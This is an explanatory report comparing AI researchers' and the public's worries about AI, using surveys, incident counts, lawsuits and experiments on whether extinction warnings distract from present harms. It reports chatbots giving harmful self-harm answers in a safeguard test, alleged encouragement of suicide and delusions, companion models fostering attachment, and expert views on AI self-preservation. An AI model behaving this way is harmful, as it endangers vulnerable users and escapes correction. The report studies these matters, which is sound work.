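Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team sorted the answers by hand after trying software that groups texts by topic and finding it unhelpful. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories, which the team refined to 51 before coding the rest. Each answer could go into up to three categories, so the published shares add up to about 137%. The table shows a selection.

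| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use (deliberate harm, for example by criminals) | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control (whether AI follows human values and instructions) | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
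| Nothing | 1.4% |

No single worry dominates, though nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Responsible AI UK notes that few of these respondents described a specific case. One person wrote only that AI "can be misused in the wrong hands", which the team filed under misuse, though it would fit just as well under malicious use.

The figure for extinction also depends on how answers were categorized. The team had separate categories for existential risk, alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). These four add up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, if no answer was counted in more than one of them. That total overstates fear of catastrophe because some of these people had smaller problems in mind, such as one who worried about high-stakes decisions made with AI that might not share our interests.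 The share whose greatest worry was losing control of AI is probably between 3% and 10%. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to start a pandemic might be counted only under malicious use.

Researchers' greatest worries differed widely depending on their beliefs about the future of AI. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry and 2% named hype. Among those who didn't, 1% named existential risk or alignment and 10% named hype. Researchers in companies were as likely as academics to name existential risk.

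### Why 3% and 5% don't conflict

Few researchers called extinction their greatest worry, which is compatible with the median estimate of 5% in the AI Impacts survey. A hundred researchers could all give extinction a 5% chance while only three put it first, if the other 97 worried more about fake videos in elections, which they considered almost certain. Even if all hundred put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand, three might still name it first because nothing else would be as bad.

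People often don't worry about harms in proportion to their probability multiplied by their severity, so a researcher could believe in a one-in-twenty chance of extinction without ranking it as the top concern. A heavy smoker can know that cigarettes may well kill him and still worry mainly about this month's rent. Still, no other harm on the list comes close to extinction in severity, which gives some reason to suspect that some of the 5% answers were casual. The surveys can't settle this, because they used different samples about eight months apart.

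The UCL question had no suggested answers, so it shows which danger researchers think of first, but not how likely they think it is or what they would have named second. The AI Impacts question provides a probability but no ranking, and it mentions extinction to people who may not have been thinking about it.

A third kind of question, whether researchers should be concerned, produces a much larger number. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. It is easy to agree that somebody should be concerned, and "catastrophic" can mean much less than extinction.

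O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% figure as a correction to the field of AI safety. The figure is good evidence that extinction doesn't dominate researchers' worries, but it doesn't show that the other 97% consider the danger negligible. Whether talk of extinction distracts from other harms is a separate question. A future survey could ask each researcher to list five worries in order and give a probability for each.

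### Similar fears, different hopes

O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers with the public by reusing questions from a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. Both groups chose from a list of ways AI could harm people's lives, and the top three for each were disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact. Some of the agreement may be due to the list, because people could choose only what was on it.

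The two groups differed much more on benefits. 9% of researchers said AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the UK public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The researchers came from all over the world and answered about a year later than the public. The team checked the British researchers separately and found no major differences from the rest.

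O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a study by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), which found a similar pattern in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists and a separate survey of the public. Bao and colleagues used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar combinations of answers, and identified five profiles.

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
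| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous (moderate risks and benefits) | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent (low risks and low benefits) | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists was ambivalent, expecting AI to do both a great deal of good and a great deal of damage. About 62% of scientists see high benefits (the positive and the ambivalent), compared with 26% of the public. If the sceptics are people who see high risks and few benefits, then about 50% of scientists and 47% of the public see high risks, and almost all of the difference between scientists and the public is about benefits.

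### Pew's comparison and the question of regulation

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allows a closer comparison, because both groups lived in the United States and answered identical questions at about the same time. Pew surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October. It drew the experts from authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, which ranged from research meetings to trade shows and events on ethics and government. About 12% of the people on its expert list completed the survey. In the table, "highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned.

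| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Expect a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally more than harm them | 76% | 24% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
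| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Fear that the government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | 58% |
| Fear that it will go too far | 28% | 21% |

The experts were generally enthusiastic about AI, but 56% feared that the government would do too little to regulate it. Only 15% were more concerned than excited, so at least 41% held that fear without being mainly worried about AI. Campaigners can use this as evidence that a person can like the technology, understand it well and still want the government to do more, though it doesn't show which rules the experts wanted.

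Many experts also doubted that government and companies would handle AI well. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 53% of experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 62% of the public. It also found that 55% of experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the public. In the UCL survey, two-thirds of researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should bear responsibility for their effects.

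Pew did this fieldwork before the 2024 presidential election and before AI agents came into wide use. Public concern has hardly changed since. The experts' answers are harder to update because no comparable survey has repeated the questions.

### A more recent comparison with a gloomier sample

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), published in November, is a newer comparison based on 2025 answers from 76 AI practitioners in universities and industry and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. In their sample, 46% of practitioners and 83% of the public considered AI's current effect on society negative. For the longer term, the figures were 51% and 77%.

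The gap between the groups is large enough to take seriously, even with so few practitioners, but the percentages for each group are much less reliable. In Pew's survey, 34% of the public expected a negative effect on the country over 20 years, compared with 77% in Loakman and Lin's survey. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a site where people swap surveys, which may have attracted people who dislike AI. Differences in country, date and wording could also have contributed.

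The recruitment may also have affected Loakman and Lin's results on copyright. They found that 90% of the public and 64% of practitioners opposed letting companies train AI on public data without explicit consent. The UCL team asked a similar question and found much less disagreement between researchers and the public. In that study, 47% of academic researchers and 37% of the UK public chose explicit permission from creators, but a quarter of the public had no opinion. Among people with an opinion, about half of each group chose it.

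### Does knowledge make people more optimistic?

Some researchers assume that people would worry less if they understood AI better. Experts do have more experience with it. In 2024, 98% of the experts Pew surveyed had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Among users, 61% of experts and 33% of the public found chatbots extremely or very helpful. Because experts get more out of chatbots, they have good reason to expect more from them.

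But experts are about as worried as the public about false information and bias, which would be surprising if knowledge generally calmed people. Loakman and Lin also found no significant difference between members of the public who worked in technology outside AI and everyone else, though the first group had only about 64 people. Scientists do not always worry less than the public about their own field. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*, a review of earlier surveys, reports that nanotechnology scientists were perhaps more worried than the public about effects on health and the environment.

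Experts' views also varied with how well they knew ideas from AI safety. In Field's survey, 63% of experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Experts who knew the theory better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

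Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between familiarity and opinion was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion, and people who already fear a catastrophe have more reason to read about one. Field also randomly gave each expert one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. The warnings made no clear difference to opinions, but only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

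The pattern of the experts' disagreements suggests that they were picturing different kinds of AI. Some saw future AI as a tool, and tended to believe that it would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off, and that the risks were overstated. Others pictured an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Experts who differ in this way can agree about every system that exists today and still disagree about the risk of extinction.

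### Money, trust and personal benefit

People who earn their living from AI have a financial reason to think well of it, and Pew found some sign that this affects their views. Among experts at private companies, 39% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 60% at universities. In the UCL survey, company researchers were more likely than others to say the public worries too much.

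But company salaries can't explain most of the gap with the public. About 77% of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Even if this group included all the researchers who thought the risks outweigh the benefits (9% of respondents), they would make up only about 12% of it (9 ÷ 0.77), less than half the public's 28%. Academics also have a stake in AI, since they depend on grants and reputations. And 40% of Pew's experts were students, many of whom presumably hoped for a career in AI.

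Experts and the public distrust companies almost equally, so that distrust doesn't explain the gap either. Part of the gap might come from distrust of AI scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was having unintended consequences.

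Differences in personal benefit best fit the pattern of disagreement between experts and the public. The largest gap in the Pew table, 52 points, is over whether AI will do the respondent more good than harm. The two groups also differ widely on job losses, but hardly at all on false information and bias, which can affect anyone. An engineer whose pay has doubled and a copywriter who has lost half her clients may agree that chatbots spread falsehoods, but they are unlikely to agree on whether AI is good for the country.

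The experts expected AI to eliminate jobs, including in their own trade. Half of them predicted fewer jobs for software engineers, about the same share as the public, and 62% predicted fewer for truck drivers, almost twice the public's share. They may have been more confident than the public of finding other work. It is also possible that people who think AI is good for everyone assume it will be good for them. Pew surveyed people at only one point in time, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

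### Who counts as an expert

The results depend considerably on who counts as an expert. In Pew's survey, 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive long-term effect, compared with 33% of Loakman and Lin's practitioners. The mix of men and women also matters. Among Pew's experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect on the country, and men outnumbered women by more than three to one. With equal numbers of each, the overall figure would have been about 50%, still almost three times the public's 17%. Even the women were twice as likely as the public to be optimistic.

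The choice of experts affects the size of the gap in optimism, but in all these surveys experts are more optimistic than the public. Part of the gap probably existed before the experts learned much about AI. People who expect a technology to do harm seldom choose a career building it, and those who come to expect harm later may leave. The experts who remain will then be more optimistic than their knowledge alone would make them. Following students from before their first AI course into their careers would help show how much of the gap was there at the start.

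AI safety, by contrast, tends to attract people who are more worried about catastrophic risks. On Field's scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), average agreement that these risks are overstated was 3.57 among industry professionals, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. Only about ten safety researchers took part, and most came from the same Cambridge fellowship. A legislator who invites five AI experts to a hearing could therefore hear that catastrophe is a serious danger or that people exaggerate it, depending on whether the experts were found through a safety fellowship or a trade show.

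## The harms campaigners document, and whether extinction warnings distract from them

Campaigners have strong evidence that people use generative AI to make sexual images of others. They also point to serious but disputed allegations that chatbots contributed to suicides. They know very little about how common most other harms are. Some complain that warnings about extinction draw attention away from their work on these harms. In experiments with 10,800 people, reading such warnings did not consistently lower concern about present harms, but the experiments did not test lawmakers, funders or journalists.

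### Who the campaigners are and how they build a case

Consumer groups, such as the Norwegian Consumer Council, ask whether a chatbot is safe to sell. Human rights groups, including Amnesty International and Big Brother Watch, look at how police forces, employers and governments use AI on people. Child safety groups include 5Rights Foundation, which lobbies for safer product design, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse imagery online and gets it removed. Trade unions deal with AI used to monitor or dismiss workers, and Britain's Trades Union Congress published a draft AI bill in 2024. AI safety groups, such as the Future of Life Institute, concentrate on frontier AI and have fewer cases to document because the disaster they fear most hasn't happened.

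For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, repeatedly sent ChatGPT the same 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and classed 53% of 1,200 responses as harmful. The test showed that ChatGPT's safeguards could fail, but not how often real teenagers got such answers, because the researchers chose the prompts.

Other groups file complaints with regulators. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. Lawsuits can uncover more evidence, because a court can make a company hand over chat logs and internal messages that no outside researcher could see. However, a plaintiff's complaint gives only one side's account. Campaigners also testify to legislators, who can question them but seldom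 learn how typical their examples are.

### From the 2023 reports to the 2026 demands

*Ghost in the Machine*, from the Norwegian Consumer Council, and *Generating Harms*, from the Washington privacy group EPIC, both appeared within seven months of ChatGPT's release. Few cases were available by then, so both reports used early incidents and the record of older systems to describe likely harms, including manipulation, false information, discrimination and loss of privacy. They are more useful for identifying possible harms than for measuring them.

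By 2026 campaigners had more cases and more specific demands. Save the Children's *Global coalition tells governments to make AI safe for children* (2026) describes a joint statement that 5Rights coordinated in July for more than 50 organisations and experts. They want ten measures, including "precertification", under which a company would have to show that a system affecting children is safe before selling it. This would reverse the burden of proof, because campaigners now usually have to show that a product has hurt a child.

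The coalition also cites a consultation of more than 1,100 children in 49 countries, whose biggest concern (68%) was that algorithms amplify fake information. The consultation is evidence of these children's worries, not of harm to them, and it is not a random sample.

In Britain, the main document is *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers. After taking more than 70 written submissions and holding ten hearings, the committee concluded that the law places too much responsibility on organisations that use AI systems and too little on the companies that build them. Regulators also lack the power to test a system before its release, according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee wants an AI bill and a single regulator. Rijo (2026) reports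 in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee's 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions.

The government missed its deadline of 14 November to reply. On 1 December, ten representatives of rights groups and a Cambridge research centre wrote to the prime minister. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) asks for a bill that would:

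- place duties on everyone who develops or uses AI systems
- ban uses that are incompatible with human rights
- set up an independent regulator with enough power and money
- ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI
- allow no exemptions that weaken people's protection

The letter relies heavily on the committee's findings, but some of the letter's signatories had given evidence to the committee's inquiry. *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Alton, 2025) records that Big Brother Watch and Privacy International gave evidence, and the transcript *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2025) shows that JUSTICE, a law reform group, did too. The committee also questioned technology firms, regulators and the minister for AI, so its agreement adds some weight to the groups' claims, but treating the report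 and the letter as two separate confirmations would count some of the same evidence twice.

### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 cases in 2025 in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a separate monitor, which found 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. That rate would produce about 3,900 a year (326 × 12), nearly 11 times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025.

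The difference comes mainly from method. Human editors check each entry in the AI Incident Database, which makes it more reliable but slower and biased towards English-language news. The OECD's software collects press reports in many languages. Both depend on somebody reporting the case, and a single entry might be as large as the Grok scandal or as small as a near miss that hurt nobody.

Neither database adjusts its incident counts for how much people use AI. Reported incidents rose by 55% in 2025, but ChatGPT's weekly users more than quadrupled in the year and a half to February 2026, so AI could have become safer per use even as incidents rose. In a business survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

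### Sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery

Three organisations produce the main counts of AI-made sexual images. The IWF's analysts assess suspected abuse material, and its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* gives their results for video. In the United States, companies must report child abuse material they discover to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which published its totals in its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. CCDH used a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok generated between 29 December 2025 and 9 January 2026 to estimate how many were sexualized, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

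| Source | What it counted | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWF, 2025 | AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse | 3,443 | 63,682 criminal videos | 5.4% |
| NCMEC, 2025 | Reports with any link to generative AI | 1.5 million | 21.3 million reports | 7% |
| NCMEC, 2025 | Reports of offenders possessing, making or trying to make AI abuse material | 182,000 | 21.3 million reports | 0.9% |
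| CCDH, 2025–26 | Sexualized images by Grok | 3 million | 4.6 million images | 65% |
| CCDH, 2025–26 | Those that appear to show children | 23,000 | 4.6 million images | 0.5% |

NCMEC received 4,700 AI-linked reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 22-fold rise in the last year is easy to misread because Amazon submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning data it had collected to train AI models. According to an Amazon statement discussed by Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, none of the 380,000 reports the company sent in the first half of 2025 concerned AI-generated images; they were matches with known pictures of real victims.

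Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* criticises newspapers for treating such reports as evidence of a surge in AI-made images. It also criticises the New York Times for a correction that didn't fully explain the error. The 182,000 reports about offenders are a better measure, but many concern attempts. About 7,000 of the 182,000 involve a user who had generated or possessed AI abuse material.

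The IWF's figures are smaller and more reliable, because its analysts look at the material. They found 13 AI videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that they identified 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The headline's 40% understates the growth, because it compares six months with twelve. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be 2.8 times 2025's.

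IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) acknowledges that AI material is still a comparatively small part of what its analysts deal with. The true share is probably higher than their count. The analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the real victim and can tell the scene never took place, so they may mistake convincing images of unfamiliar children for photographs.

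CCDH's sample was large enough that sampling error hardly affects its overall estimate. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 images were sexualized, which gives a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images. The estimate for children is based on only about 100 sampled images, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 18,500 to 27,500. Vergnolle's figure of at least 23,000 child abuse images seems to come from this estimate. If so, it is an extrapolation rather than a count, and "sexualized" covers more than the legal definition of abuse material.

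CCDH used AI to help sort the images, so classification errors could matter more than sampling errors. It also didn't assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports a separate New York Times estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The Times counted only women and covered nine days, so its lower figure doesn't contradict CCDH's.

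AI's role in the harm is clearer here than in almost any other case. Grok made about 190 sexualized images a minute, which no group of people with editing software could have matched. The IWF also argues that AI-generated abuse material feeds sexual interest in children and raises the risk of physical abuse. That may be true, but a count of images can't show it. Researchers would have to follow offenders over time and separate the effect of the images from the interest that led people to look for them.

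### Fraud and disinformation

Fraud is much harder to count. Stanford HAI describes two cases from 2025. Scammers used deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans, mostly older women, that they were in a private relationship with him, and some sent money. After the American retailer Joann filed for bankruptcy, criminals set up convincing copies of its website and stole shoppers' card details. Security experts said AI tools now let people clone a website in minutes without writing code.

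Both are real harms, but neither case includes a total. Suppose a bank records 10,000 impersonation scams in a year and finds cloned voices in 500. AI may have added fewer than 500 scams, because some of the criminals would otherwise have phoned and faked the voice themselves. It may also have added more, because a chatbot could have written the scripts for many of the other scams without leaving a trace. Estimating AI's effect would require a comparison, for example between types of fraud that AI makes much easier and types that it hardly helps.

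The harm from disinformation is also hard to measure, because a falsehood does damage only if somebody believes it or acts on it. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The US communications regulator fined the political consultant responsible $6 million. Investigators could establish who made the recording and roughly how many people it reached, but not how many stayed at home because of it.

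Accuracy tests are sometimes used as a substitute for measures of harm, but they only measure how often models make errors. In one test that Stanford HAI reports, the leading models introduced false information into 1.8% to 5.4% of the summaries they wrote. In another, which asked 6,000 factual questions and took off points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer, hallucination rates ranged from 22% to 94%. The harm from a wrong answer can range from a few wasted minutes, if the user checks and discards it, to a death, if it concerns a drug dose and the user relies on it.

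### Chatbots and self-harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, discussed methods with him and offered to help write a note, and that OpenAI had rushed the model to market. OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal reply. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had evaded its safeguards and broken its terms of use.

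Both accounts can be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous answers in between. The court can use the logs to establish what ChatGPT wrote, but it also has to decide whether Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had written something else.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following Florida's suit in June, and the company also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for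 the whole industry.

All of these are allegations, and a case can advance far without a court deciding whether they are true. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a suit, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would break the law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer to proceed. The company and Google, which the family had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. Neither the ruling nor the settlement established that the chatbot caused the boy's death.

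The private suits and the state suits also raise different legal questions. In California, parents who sue over a death generally have to show that the product was more likely than not a substantial factor in it, but they don't have to show it was the only one. A state that accuses a company of deceiving customers usually doesn't have to connect the deception to any particular death. The states could therefore win without anyone proving that ChatGPT caused a suicide. OpenAI could also win an individual case because of the facts of that death, even if it misled the public about safety.

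To judge from a list of deaths how dangerous chatbots are, readers also need to know roughly how many vulnerable people use them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million of the 800 million it had at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or about 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, around 90,000 of a billion chatbot users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Some of them would have talked to a chatbot shortly before they died, so the timing alone is weak evidence that a chatbot contributed to a death.

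The same reasoning does not prove that chatbots are safe. An extra 1,000 deaths a year would be a disaster but would be hard to detect in a total of 90,000. Chatbots may also have persuaded some people to get help, and those people have no reason to sue. A company could learn more by introducing each new safeguard to a random group of users first and comparing how many users in each group later show signs of crisis, although it would have to justify making the others wait.

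Studies of chatbots' behaviour give some idea of how they might contribute. Stanford HAI describes a test in which researchers sent four models 368 prompts from people seeking companionship. The models encouraged attachment, for example by acting human or agreeing when they shouldn't, more often than they set limits, for example by directing the user to other people. Another team examined over 35,000 excerpts from conversations with Replika, a companion app, and found harms that included verbal abuse and encouragement of self-harm. The excerpts came from an online community of users, who may well have shared the most disturbing ones, so they are better evidence of what Replika could do than of how often it did it.

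### Discrimination and loss of privacy

The figures on discrimination are the least satisfactory. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, flags workers for discipline without good reason, and recognises faces in public places. In a letter, Open Rights Group and its fellow signatories add that automated systems have led to Black people being refused housing and welfare, but they give no totals. Much of this software isn't generative AI, although the signatories also object to the use of ChatGPT in asylum decisions.

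The people affected often don't know that an AI system was involved, as the committee points out, so they can't complain about it. Measuring the harm well would require the records of everyone the system assessed. Suppose a council's software wrongly refuses 6% of eligible Black applicants and 3% of eligible white applicants, which is a serious disparity. If the officials it replaced had wrongly refused 8% and 4%, the software would have reduced the errors for both groups, but Black applicants would still be wrongly refused at twice the rate. Whether AI "caused" the discrimination then depends on whether one compares the software with the old officials or with fair treatment. A refused applicant is entitled to the comparison with fair treatment, even if the software made fewer errors than the officials.

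Stanford HAI reports that nobody has the standardised data needed to track fairness or privacy over time. The average score on an index of how much the developers of leading models disclose rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Campaigners have to argue from individual cases partly because the companies hold the records that would show how typical those cases are.

Amazon reported to NCMEC that it had found hundreds of thousands of matches with known pictures of abused children in material it had gathered for AI training. The press drew mistaken conclusions about AI-generated images from these reports, but they provide an unusually concrete number for assessing privacy risks. If images that are illegal to possess can end up in training data, ordinary family photographs almost certainly do too. The harm is less clear when a model is trained on someone's photograph but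 never reproduces it.

### The distraction argument

Many people who work on these harms are impatient with talk of extinction. Their argument has a simple form:

1. Attention to AI's dangers is limited.
2. Warnings about extinction take up some of that attention.

*Conclusion:* present harms get less attention than they would otherwise.

In 2023, the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had already argued in the same journal in 2016 that fears about future AI were drawing attention from systems already in use, and *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports a similar concern among specialists. Critics can also cite the University College London survey, in which only 3% of researchers named extinction as their greatest worry, as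 a sign that public debate gives extinction too much space.

In a sharper version of the distraction argument, published by The Wire Science, company leaders point to a hypothetical threat because doing so requires them to sacrifice much less than dealing with the harms their products already cause. That would explain why executives sign warnings about their own technology. But a warning can be true even if it is convenient for a company, and an executive who hopes to distract people may fail.

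*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms. Critics say that talk of extinction makes AI seem powerful and so attracts investment. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development then made people more afraid. Even if extinction talk did bring in money, that wouldn't show that it led anyone to neglect present harms. The paper accepts that executives who lobby for self-regulation could distract from those harms, but this objection is to the lobbying and would apply whatever danger the executives talked about.

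### What the survey experiments found

Researchers can test the argument by checking whether people who read about extinction become less concerned about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

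The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the items would differ in content but not tone. They assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group saw five items about AI as a threat to humanity, another saw five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third saw five about AI's benefits. A control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

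The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. The last column is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. The researchers had registered 69 in advance, and three or four of those would normally pass the usual 5% threshold by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5).

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
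|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
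| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and most of the changes were slight increases. Participants in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

One result fits the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The third experiment didn't repeat the finding. Calculating from its published figures gives a range of plausible effects from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4 on the ten-point scale. A small distracting effect is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely,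 at least for people who read five headlines and answer straight away.

A more basic limitation of the experiments is that participants rated each danger separately and could give all of them ten out of ten, whereas the distraction argument is about attention, which people have to divide. A parent might say that a child's maths and reading matter equally and still have only one free evening to help. Participants also came from an online panel rather than a random sample, and a few headlines can't reproduce years of news coverage. Hoes states the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

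### Lawmakers, funders and the press

Legislatures, foundations and newspapers have limited time, money and space, so distraction is more plausible there than in a questionnaire. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments didn't cover these institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. The review treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

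British policy offers some evidence for both sides. According to a UK Parliament transcript, a witness told the human rights inquiry that the government had described the scope of its promised AI bill as "tomorrow’s models, not today’s". The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. This seems to show extinction warnings distracting from present harms, but the committee itself thought the government had concentrated on economic growth. A government that wanted few rules might have found a narrow bill about future models convenient even without those warnings.

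The committee's own inquiry suggests that extinction warnings don't necessarily distract from these harms. Lord Alton, who chaired the hearings in 2025, quoted Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton on AI's threat to humanity when he introduced the inquiry's work. The committee then wrote a report about discrimination, privacy and people's right to a remedy. The extinction warning seems to have served as a reason to look at AI in general, though one committee's example isn't enough to establish what usually happens.

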